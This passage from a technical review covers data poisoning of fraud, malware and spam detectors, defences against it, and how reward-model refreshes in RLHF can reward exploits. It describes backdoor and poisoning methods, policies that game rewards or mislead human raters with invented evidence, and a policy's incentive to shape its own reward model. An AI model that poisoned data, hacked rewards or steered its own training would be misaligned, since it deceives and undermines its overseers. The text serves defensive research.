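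When the attacker lacked full knowledge of the detector, the accepted frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. An attacker with that share of the traffic could hardly move the centre in Kloft and Laskov's model. But the fraud detectors compare each transfer with the same customer's recent behaviour, such as the average amount over the past 30 days, and a few large transfers can change one customer's averages considerably.

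These averages change as soon as the bank accepts a fraud, even before it retrains the detector. The sums stolen therefore reflect simple evasion and altered customer profiles as well as poisoned training data. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks generally made no substantial difference, which suggests that retraining was not the main cause of the losses. The neural network was an exception when the attacker knew everything about it. Its losses with weekly retraining were between €728,843 and €913,697, nearly twice those with retraining every two weeks.

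The bank's detectors also gave less weight to older transactions. During training, each transaction had a weight of e^(−t/k), where t is its age and k is half a year, so a two-month-old transaction counted for 72% as much as a new one. The experiments did not vary this rate, so they do not show whether reducing the weights more slowly would have reduced the losses.

Two assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that the bank protects a customer only when the detector flags a fraud. Real customers may notice missing money and report it, which would also correct the labels. The second is that the attacker can read the victims' transaction histories. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) observes that only a handful of studies have examined attacks on card fraud detectors, and that the main ones also assume this access.

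As a countermeasure, Paladini and colleagues added artificial frauds to the training data at every retraining. They made these by copying real transfers, keeping the amount and time but changing details that a fraudster cannot easily imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. They added the copies that the detector had failed to recognise, labelled as fraud. This almost stopped the attack on XGBoost when the attacker lacked full knowledge. It helped the combination of random forest and autoencoder much less, and in one configuration the attacker stole more than before. False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector.

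### Malware detectors that look for unusual files

Malware defenders who can label only a few new files often choose the unusual ones, which the centroid detector would discard. An attacker must therefore make the poisoned files look unusual enough to be chosen, while the malware that later exploits them must look ordinary.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested whether an attacker can manage both evasion and poisoning. Their defender used a neural network to recognise malware and a separate drift detector to choose the 500 most unusual new files for inspection. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and planted a backdoor by adding a pattern to correctly labelled harmless files. The researchers assumed that every file added at retraining came from the attacker.

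On its own, the malware classifier was easy to poison. On BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs, the defender started with more than 22,000 files, and 100 poisoned files were enough to make the classifier accept all the malware that contained the pattern. On a set of Android apps, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with 500 poisoned files.

The attack was less reliable when the malware also had to escape inspection, and adding more poisoned files sometimes made it less successful. Some of the drift detectors used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a few numbers, then tries to reconstruct it. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files, the autoencoder has to keep their compressed versions apart, but there is limited room near the centre of the harmless files. It may therefore place files with the attacker's pattern further out, where malware with the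 same pattern looks unusual. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. The distance did not grow with a larger autoencoder, so defenders cannot rely on this effect.

Yang, Lie and Papernot simulated a single retraining. An attacker working over several rounds might add a little poison each time and check whether the malware still escapes inspection, but their experiment does not show whether this would work.

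Some newer detectors reduce the need for analysts by labelling new files themselves. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a malware detector that trains further on its own predictions for unlabelled files. This resembles the centroid detector more closely, since the next version can learn the current version's mistakes. The paper acknowledges that poisoned files in the unlabelled data could affect the updates, and leaves defences to future work. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* notes that the existing continual learning methods it reviewed did not address robustness to attack.

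## Checks on new data and new models, and the attacks they miss

Many of the attacks described so far would fail if the defender checked new data before training on it, or checked the new detector before deploying it. Defenders have several such checks, but each misses some kind of attack.

### Limits on what one source can contribute

The earliest check is based on who supplied an example, not on what it contains. Bursztein advises defenders to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Defenders can cap the number of examples from each user, or give less weight to each further report from the same user.

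If an account's second report counts half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on, then fifty reports from one account count as much as 4.5 reports from separate accounts. In the earlier example of a spam campaign, outnumbering the honest complaints took 40 accounts without a limit and 1,961 with a cap of one report each. With these declining weights, it would take 436 accounts at 50 reports each. Compared with a strict cap, declining weights preserve more information from honest people who report a lot of mail, but they let an attacker succeed with fewer accounts.

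Both limits apply to accounts, and one person can control many accounts. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and IP addresses, and thinks the industry's widespread use of rate limits is a major reason these markets have grown. He is writing about limits on how often an attacker can test a filter, but an attacker can use the same accounts to send mail or cast votes.

Limits per source also do little against attacks that need few examples. In Nelson's small tests, about ten focused-attack messages kept most target messages from being classified as ham when the attacker knew half the words in each target. An attacker could send each of the ten from a different address.

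### Testing each message before training on it

Reject On Negative Impact, a defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2008, measures how much training on a message would harm a spam filter. The defender trains a small filter twice, once with the new message and once without it, and tests both versions on mail with known labels. If the version trained with the message makes many more mistakes, the defender leaves the message out of the real training set.

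In a small first test, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They tried 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 copies of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every dictionary attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more ham messages on average, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these numbers would have caught all the attack messages without a false alarm.

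The trial filter needs a small training set, because adding one message to 10,000 would change too few verdicts to measure. But a filter trained on only 20 messages is unstable, which is probably why some ordinary spam did so much damage. If more than 120 ordinary messages had been tested, the two groups might have overlapped.

Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, with 100 training messages and 100 test messages in each trial. They first measured the effects of 50 ordinary messages, then rejected any new message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. This again caught every dictionary message, but it also wrongly rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. A filter trained on the remaining mail recognised 95% of ham instead of 97%, but 87% of spam instead of 80%, so some of the rejected messages had apparently been making the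 filter less accurate overall.

The defence was much less effective against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

| Share of the target's words known | Targets still classified as ham, no defence | Targets still classified as ham, with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
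| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Focused attacks probably pass the check because the test messages come from the past, while the message under attack has not arrived yet. The attack message looks harmless unless the test set happens to contain something similar to the rival's bid. Pseudospam should often pass too, because its harm appears only when the spammer sends the real advertisements.

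The defence also made training take about a hundred times as long in the 2010 experiments, although the researchers had not tried to make it efficient. They warn that it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the defender retrains to learn from, because these can resemble ham more than they resemble older spam.

### Filtering out unusual examples

A cheaper approach is to discard examples that look unusual for their label. The reasoning is that poison resembling ordinary data should hardly change the detector, so harmful poison ought to stand out. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters based on this idea. They discarded examples that were

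- far from the average of their class
- far from that average along the line joining the two class averages
- a poor fit for a model trained on all the data
- outside the main directions in which the data vary
- far from their nearest neighbours.

Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. This was enough to defeat the existing attacks the researchers tried, whose designers had not accounted for filters.

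Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past the filters. They added 3% poisoned data, about 124 messages, to a training set of 4,137. This raised a linear spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the defender used. On a set of film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

A filter that compares each example with its nearest neighbours will accept a strange example if several similar ones surround it, so the attackers placed their examples close together. Removing exact duplicates would not help, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly. A filter based on class averages is harder to fool this way, because a small group of examples cannot move the average much. However, a stable average also makes the filter's limits predictable, so the attackers could search within them for the most harmful examples.

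Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the learning method, and who could choose both the contents and the labels of the poisoned examples. An attack that only changed the labels of real examples was much weaker. The attacks also became less reliable when the attacker was wrong about how the defender trained the model. In that case, the filter that discards poorly fitting examples prevented much of the damage. The results also varied with the data. Earlier work had proved that simple filters were sufficient for two sets of images, but could not prove this for the spam and film review data. The researchers speculate that text is easier to attack because it has more features and the classes are harder to separate.

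Another type of filter uses when each example arrived. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method by Cretu and others, which assumes that an attack appears only in short, separate periods of a long training history. An attacker who adds a little poison every week violates this assumption.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

A defender who distrusts a batch of examples might train a trial model on that batch alone to see whether the model learns anything harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that a batch can pass this test and still create a backdoor once the defender mixes it with clean data.

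In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from such data if it starts as a copy of the model that wrote it. Here, a copy trained only on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

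Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions do not involve that task. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

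L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when a prompt contains the name. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) would leave L at 0.03.

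The effect also occurred in a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled images of other digits, the network mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%.

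In a third experiment, the poisoned data were answers that exploited a grading rule, written under a prompt that asked for such answers. A model trained only on these answers gave misaligned responses to other questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When four fifths of the training data were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

The attack works only if the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared. The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data, and there must be enough poisoned examples. The attack on Qwen3-8B took about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones, so a test that adds one example at a time would miss it.

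The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers had constructed, and nobody has yet tested the effect on a spam or malware detector. The digit experiment makes the effect plausible in these detectors, because it also involved a classifier and false labels. A defender can reduce the risk by testing a suspicious batch together with the data that will accompany it in training. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal an example's source, such as a distinctive template, but did not test this.

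### Guarantees from a vote among separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from poisoned examples without having to find them. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on every new input. The defender assigns each example to a part using a fixed calculation on its content, so adding an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

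Suppose 50 models judge an email, and 35 call it ham while 15 call it spam. In the worst case, each poisoned message turns one ham vote into a spam vote and narrows the margin by two. After nine such messages, the vote is 26 to 24 and the email still gets through. A tenth could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the rule for breaking ties. If ties go against the original winner, the number of added examples that the verdict is certain to withstand is

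(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2, rounded down.

Here that is 9.5, rounded down to nine. The guarantee holds whatever the nine messages contain and however the defender labels them. It is weaker if the attacker alters existing examples. Altering one amounts to removing it and adding another, which can affect two models, so the same vote is certain to withstand only four alterations.

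Nine messages are less than 0.1% of a training set of 10,000, while the dictionary attack used about 100. To guarantee a verdict against 100 poisoned messages, the defender would need at least 200 models, each trained on about 50 messages, and nearly all of them would have to agree. Models trained on so little data are often wrong. Levine and Feizi's results for two sets of images show the trade-off. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed not to change if an attacker added or removed up to the number of training examples in the last column.

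| Images | Training examples | Models | Accuracy without poison | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the defender can use thousands of models. With the photographs, adding models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee. The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images. In that case, 1,000 models withstood 392 false labels on the photographs with an accuracy of 89%. This defence could help against forged votes on other people's mail, but not against a spammer who writes the messages.

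These guarantees understate the protection because they assume one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many false labels each model could tolerate. On the photographs, their guarantee for 10 models covered up to 26.5% more false labels than a guarantee for 1,000 models. Their method applies only to changed labels, and the main tests used an idealised, infinitely wide neural network. For poisoning in general, they still regard voting among separately trained models as the best defence with a guarantee.

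Voting can also protect against far more poisoning than its guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test on preference data (records of which of two answers someone judged better). The experimenters manipulated 10% of the data to promote a chosen name or topic, such as Starbucks. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single small language model, but at most 3% of the time against a vote among 20. This may be because each of the 20 models received only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, too few to teach it the behaviour.

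A vote among a handful of models gives much less protection. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a vote among five models was one of the six defences that did little to stop Bi-Iocane. Such a vote can guarantee its verdict only when there are at most two poisoned files, and the attack used 100 for each target.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the attacker's pattern would not fool the models without poisoned training data. The guarantee's limit applies to all the poison in the training set, including poison from earlier rounds of retraining. If the defender keeps old data, an attacker who adds one message a week will exceed a limit of nine in the tenth week. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker's examples don't change the other examples. But when a detector labels its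 own new data, a poisoned version can mislabel honest examples, and these may end up in every part of the next training set.

### Checks on the finished detector

After training, a defender can try to repair a poisoned filter by moving its thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so most spam may still score higher than most ham. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and used its scores for the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never marked ham as spam and was unsure about only a moderate amount of it. But it was also unsure about almost all spam, even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned, so the user would still have to sort the mail by hand.

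Before releasing a new version, defenders can also test it against known answers or compare it with the previous version. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a selected set of attacks and normal content that the new version must classify accurately. He also recommends a dark launch, in which both versions classify live traffic but only the old version's verdicts take effect, so that engineers can compare the two sets of verdicts. They can instead try the new version on a small fraction of users or run it on past traffic.

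These checks should catch a dictionary attack easily, since a filter that blocks a third of legitimate mail will fail almost any test. A targeted attack is harder to catch because it changes very few verdicts. Bi-Iocane, for example, hardly affected the detectors' average scores.

Even a large test set can miss an attack that affects few messages. Suppose an attack affects one in 100,000 messages and the test set contains 10,000 messages chosen at random. The set has only about a 10% chance of containing any affected message, and a single extra mistake would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Defenders can add items that attackers are likely to target, such as popular apps or election mail. Adding such items would probably have revealed the simulated attack on TikTok, but defenders cannot add a rival's bid that nobody has written yet.

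A silent trial covers far more traffic than a test set and needs no labels. It can reveal that a new version blocks a popular app, if somebody examines the changed verdicts. But retraining is supposed to change some verdicts. If the old and new versions disagree about 0.5% of a million messages a day, engineers have 5,000 disagreements a day to explain, and the few caused by the attacker may be among them. If the attacker waits until after the release to send the malware or advertisement, the trial will not include it.

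Trusted test sets also go out of date as spam and legitimate mail change. If defenders never update the set, they learn little from it about new attacks. If they add recent traffic, they have to verify the labels carefully, because some of it may come from the attacker. Koh and colleagues similarly note that trusted training data are expensive to collect, and that an attacker who poisons them can defeat a defence that relies on them.

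Comparing each release with the previous version works badly against boiling frog attacks and other slow shifts. Suppose a company blocks any release that changes more than 1% of verdicts, and an attacker causes a change of 0.8% every week. Every release passes, but after 26 weeks the detector could disagree with the original version about 21% of messages. Also comparing each release with a version from six months earlier would reveal the total change. But legitimate mail also changes over six months, so engineers would still have to examine a sample of the disagreements and decide which version was right.

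## How refreshing a reward model on a policy's output resembles detector retraining

A reward refresh, in which developers retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses, follows most of the same steps as a round of detector retraining. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version called iterated online RLHF. The researchers' reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that the training data contained too few responses of that quality, which a policy trained to score highly could supply.

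### One refresh, step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the steps in detail in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model, standing in for human raters, picked the better one in each pair. The researchers combined the new comparisons with earlier ones, trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy. They ran this cycle four times.

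Most reward models learn from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. If one leads by a point, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

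| Step | Spam or malware detector | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Many senders supply mail or files | The policy writes responses to the developers' prompts |
| Labelling | Users, analysts or antivirus engines judge each item | Raters or an AI judge choose the better of two responses |
| Training | Engineers train a new detector or update the old one | Developers train a new reward model or update the old one |
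| Testing | Engineers try known examples and live traffic | Developers try known comparisons and new policy responses |
| Deployment | Attackers see what gets through and adapt | The policy trains on the new scores and adapts |

A reward model can be updated much more often than a filter that is retrained weekly. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules, including training the reward model once on the starting policy's responses, retraining it from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and updating it after every 64. Updating after every 64 comparisons leaves no natural release dates for comparing versions, so developers have to choose which checkpoints to compare.

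### How a policy differs from a spammer

Most of the attacks on detectors poisoned between a tiny fraction of 1% and 10% of the training data. A policy can write every new example, as it did in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but its share of the whole training set depends on how much older data the developers keep. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, added about 15,000 comparisons of policy responses to about 30,000 original comparisons, so the additions made up about a third of the total. In Kloft and Laskov's model of gradual poisoning, an attacker who supplied all the traffic could move the detector any distance.

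However, a policy that writes all the data does not poison all of it. Many of its responses may be honest attempts at the task, and developers want to collect exploits that raters recognise. The harm depends on the labels, which the policy usually doesn't assign.

One exception is self-rewarding systems, in which one model both writes and judges the responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside data. Another exception is the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026), in which the reward model labels the policy's responses itself. It estimates the average score for a prompt, labels responses above the average as good and those below as bad, and trains on these labels. This resembles a detector that trains on its own decisions, because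 an exploit that the reward model overrates enters the data as a good example. The method still improved the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

A policy can fill the new data with exploits without any intent, unlike a spammer, who chooses what to send. Developers usually train a policy to raise its score while penalising it for moving away from its starting version. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If 1% of the starting policy's responses contain an exploit that scores one point more than an honest answer, and β is 0.2, the ideal policy would use the exploit in 60% of its responses.

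Real training only approximates this solution, but Baldo and colleagues observed a similar change. They trained a policy to reply to patients as a counsellor would, and the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When they trained another policy to write stories, nearly all of them came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* proves that, under three assumptions, a training step that raises the policy's reward also produces harder examples for the current reward model. The assumptions are that higher scores expose the reward model's errors, that its training loss responds to those errors, and that the penalty for leaving the starting policy doesn't cancel the effect. These assume much of what one would want to find out, but they don't require the policy to know that a refresh will happen. A policy that did know might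 have an incentive to influence the refresh, which is a separate problem.

Developers also have far more control over a policy than a mail provider has over a spammer. They can read its responses during training, roll it back to an earlier version, or replace it.

### How raters can reward an exploit without any attacker

Labels can go wrong even if every rater is honest. Suppose raters compare an honest answer with one that contains an exploit. They notice the exploit with probability d and then choose the honest answer. If they miss it, they choose the exploit, because it looks better. The exploit therefore wins a share 1 − d of the comparisons, and a reward model that fits these choices exactly learns the score gap

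score of exploit − score of honest answer = ln((1 − d) / d).

The refresh removes the exploit if raters catch it more than 50% of the time and rewards it if they catch it less often. The gap is −1.39 when they catch it 80% of the time and +0.41 when they catch it 40% of the time.

Suppose a policy has learned two exploits, inventing quotations and hiding fallacies. Raters catch the invented quotations 80% of the time and the hidden fallacies 40% of the time. The old reward model gave each exploit one point more than an honest answer. The table shows the ideal policy's responses, with β = 0.2 as before. After the refresh, the developers can restart from the original policy or continue from the latest one.

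| Kind of answer | Original policy | Trained on old scores | Refresh, restarted from original | Refresh, continued from latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 6% | 70% | 2% |
| Invented quotation | 5% | 47% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Hidden fallacy | 5% | 47% | 30% | 98% |

In both cases, the refresh removes the invented quotation but not the hidden fallacy. If the developers restart the policy, exploits still fall from 94% of responses to 30%. If they continue from the latest policy, almost all responses end up using the fallacy, because it was already common and still scores higher than an honest response. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice.

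The raters haven't changed, but they catch only 40% of the policy's exploits after the refresh, down from an average of 60% before it, because the only exploit left is the one they usually miss.

Increasing the number of comparisons between honest answers and the fallacy from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the typical error in the estimated gap from about 0.2 to about 0.02, but the reward model would only learn the wrong preference more precisely. Asking three independent raters about each pair and following the majority would make matters worse, since the majority would catch the fallacy only 35% of the time. Letting one rater's objection decide would raise this to 78%, but would also give more weight to mistaken objections to honest answers. Builders of malware datasets face a similar choice when they decide how many antivirus engines must flag a file.

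The result depends on how attractive the exploit is. If raters who miss the fallacy prefer the exploit only 70% of the time, it wins 42% of comparisons, and the refresh lowers its score slightly below that of an honest answer.

### Error rates on the policy's current responses

Experiments with human raters suggest that catch rates below 50% are realistic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

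| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On both question-answering tests, the raters went from catching most wrong answers to missing most of them. They put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the raters wrote.

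These figures don't measure d directly, because Wen and colleagues showed raters one answer at a time, and seeing a correct answer alongside might have made the error easier to spot. The models were also small by current standards, and nobody retrained a reward model on the raters' verdicts. Still, the experiment shows that a label source can become less accurate just because the policy's responses change.

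The same can happen to an AI judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for meeting a list of criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On the starting policy's medical answers, the judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria. During training, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger AI judges all rejected it. The share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

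The 10.3% has a different denominator, so the rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence of growing exploitation. With a stronger judge, the wrong share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Only the judge differed between the training runs in each subject, so its accuracy on the new answers had a large effect.

Errors that many raters share are harder to remove than random ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model learns such errors as a shift in its scores, and that more data doesn't reliably prevent this. In one illustration, a preference shifts from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.12. With β = 0.2, however, that gap would lead the ideal policy to use the favored style 17% of the time instead of 10%.

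The label source's error rate on the policy's current outputs therefore matters more than the number of new comparisons. If raters usually miss an exploit, collecting ten times as many labels from them will only reinforce it. Using better raters or giving raters more time could reverse the result with far fewer labels.

### Which detector defences carry over

Few of the detector defences described earlier have been tested directly on reward models. The conclusions here rest on analogy, except where a named experiment supports them.

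A cap on how much data each source can contribute doesn't help when one policy supplies all the responses. Developers could instead cap the number of near-identical responses or the number of labels from each rater. A cap per rater would limit the damage from one careless or dishonest person, but not from an exploit that most raters miss.

Developers also cannot hide the reward model's scores from the policy, because the policy learns from them. Bursztein, by contrast, advises filter operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, to delay it and to avoid returning confidence values. In each training run by Baldo and colleagues, the policy produced 512 scored responses per step for 200 steps, over 100,000 in all. Developers can stop training early to limit how long the policy searches for exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) notes that stopping early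 can avoid a collapse in accuracy but does not fix the evaluator's weakness.

Filters that discard unusual examples are poorly suited to a refresh. Developers collect the policy's new responses because they differ from older data, so a filter trained on the older data would tend to discard the responses they want. A filter trained on the new stories would not flag "galactic", because responses that share an exploit look normal compared with one another. Voting among reward models trained on separate parts of the data has a related weakness, because every part would contain the same exploit with the same wrong labels.

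Trusted test sets remain useful if they include the policy's current responses. Baldo and colleagues built their 15,000 new comparisons to penalise exploits they had already found. The retrained reward model scored 78.61% on the test set, while the old one scored 78.48%. When a policy trained against the new version, its score again rose while the quality of its counselling eventually declined, and most of the exploits differed from the earlier ones. The test accuracy did not predict this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that such figures can mislead because, during policy training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, which may differ greatly from those in a benchmark.

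A better test would have experts check a sample of the current comparisons without a time limit, to measure how often ordinary raters miss an exploit. With 200 comparisons that contain the exploit, the estimate would typically be off by 3.5 percentage points, which is usually accurate enough to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%. This works only if the experts can recognise the exploit themselves.

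Trusted answers can also go into training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy learned to make an AI evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented this. The result is encouraging for the use of small amounts of trusted data, but it comes from reasoning problems with known answers, and counselling and creative writing have nothing as reliable to check against.

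Developers of a reward model can also compare the new version with the old one, and they can test it more thoroughly than a mail provider can test a spam filter. A silent trial of a spam filter misses any attack that the spammer saves until after the release. Before using a new reward model to train the real policy, developers can train a trial policy against it and examine the exploits that appear.

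They can also repeat the trial with a fresh policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by McKinney and colleagues that reward functions learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new one. The paper's repaired reward functions worked for new policies in three simulated tasks, but in one, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. A trial should therefore last at least as long as the training it represents.

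Data from older or different policies restore some of the independence that a spam filter gets from its many honest senders. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once, out of concern that the responses would become too uniform. Wolf and colleagues tested older data directly and got the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round.

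Variety matters because the Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences within a pair. When 98% of a policy's responses contain the hidden fallacy, only about 3% of its pairs have the fallacy in just one answer. In the other pairs, both answers usually contain it, so the raters' choice doesn't show whether they object to it. Pairing the policy's responses with those of the original policy would raise the share of useful comparisons to more than 90%. The raters would still have to notice the fallacy. Otherwise, the extra comparisons would only confirm the fallacy's higher score.

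## When a policy gains from shaping its own reward model

When developers retrain a reward model on a policy's outputs, those outputs affect the next reward model. The policy has an incentive to shape that model only if training favours certain outputs because of their effect on later scores. The hidden fallacy in the previous section spread only because raters missed it, so no such incentive was required.

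### One output before the refresh and one after

Suppose a policy produces one output before a refresh of the reward model and one after it. Output A gets a reward of 1 now and leaves the reward model unchanged, so the policy gets 1 again later. Output B gets 0.8, but raters judge it too generously. Training on their labels makes the reward model give rewards that are too high, and the policy gets 1.5 after the refresh.

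| Output before the refresh | Reward now | Reward after the refresh | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Training on each round alone selects A, because A's immediate reward is 1 and B's is 0.8. Training on the sum selects B, because B gives up 0.2 now to gain 0.5 later. It still selects B when later rewards are discounted, as long as they count for more than 40% as much as immediate ones.

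A real refresh uses many outputs, so each has little effect. If the policy writes 1,000 outputs per round and each B contributes a thousandth of the excess reward, one B lowers the immediate reward by 0.2 and raises every later reward by 0.0005. Training would still select A if it credited each output with only one later reward, but it would select B if it credited each output with all 1,000 later rewards, which together rise by 0.5. The incentive therefore depends on both the training horizon and how training assigns credit.

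### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The paper describes a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward function after any complete history of actions and observations.

In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing a parent. Such a process is riggable, which means that the agent's policy can change the reward function it learns on average. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function

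Σ P(history | policy) · (average reward function learned from that history)

is the same for every policy.

In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends on the environment alone, and the agent's observations only help it find out which environment it is in. If μ stands for a possible environment and R for a reward function, then

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history), summed over all μ.

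The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent can choose which evidence to collect, but it cannot expect that evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If an observation could make one environment seem more likely, its absence must make that environment seem less likely, and the two effects cancel on average. A reward function that depends only on the environment therefore has the same expected value under every policy.

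An unriggable process can still be influenced. Suppose a child can ask either parent, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has an even chance of either answer whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the result.

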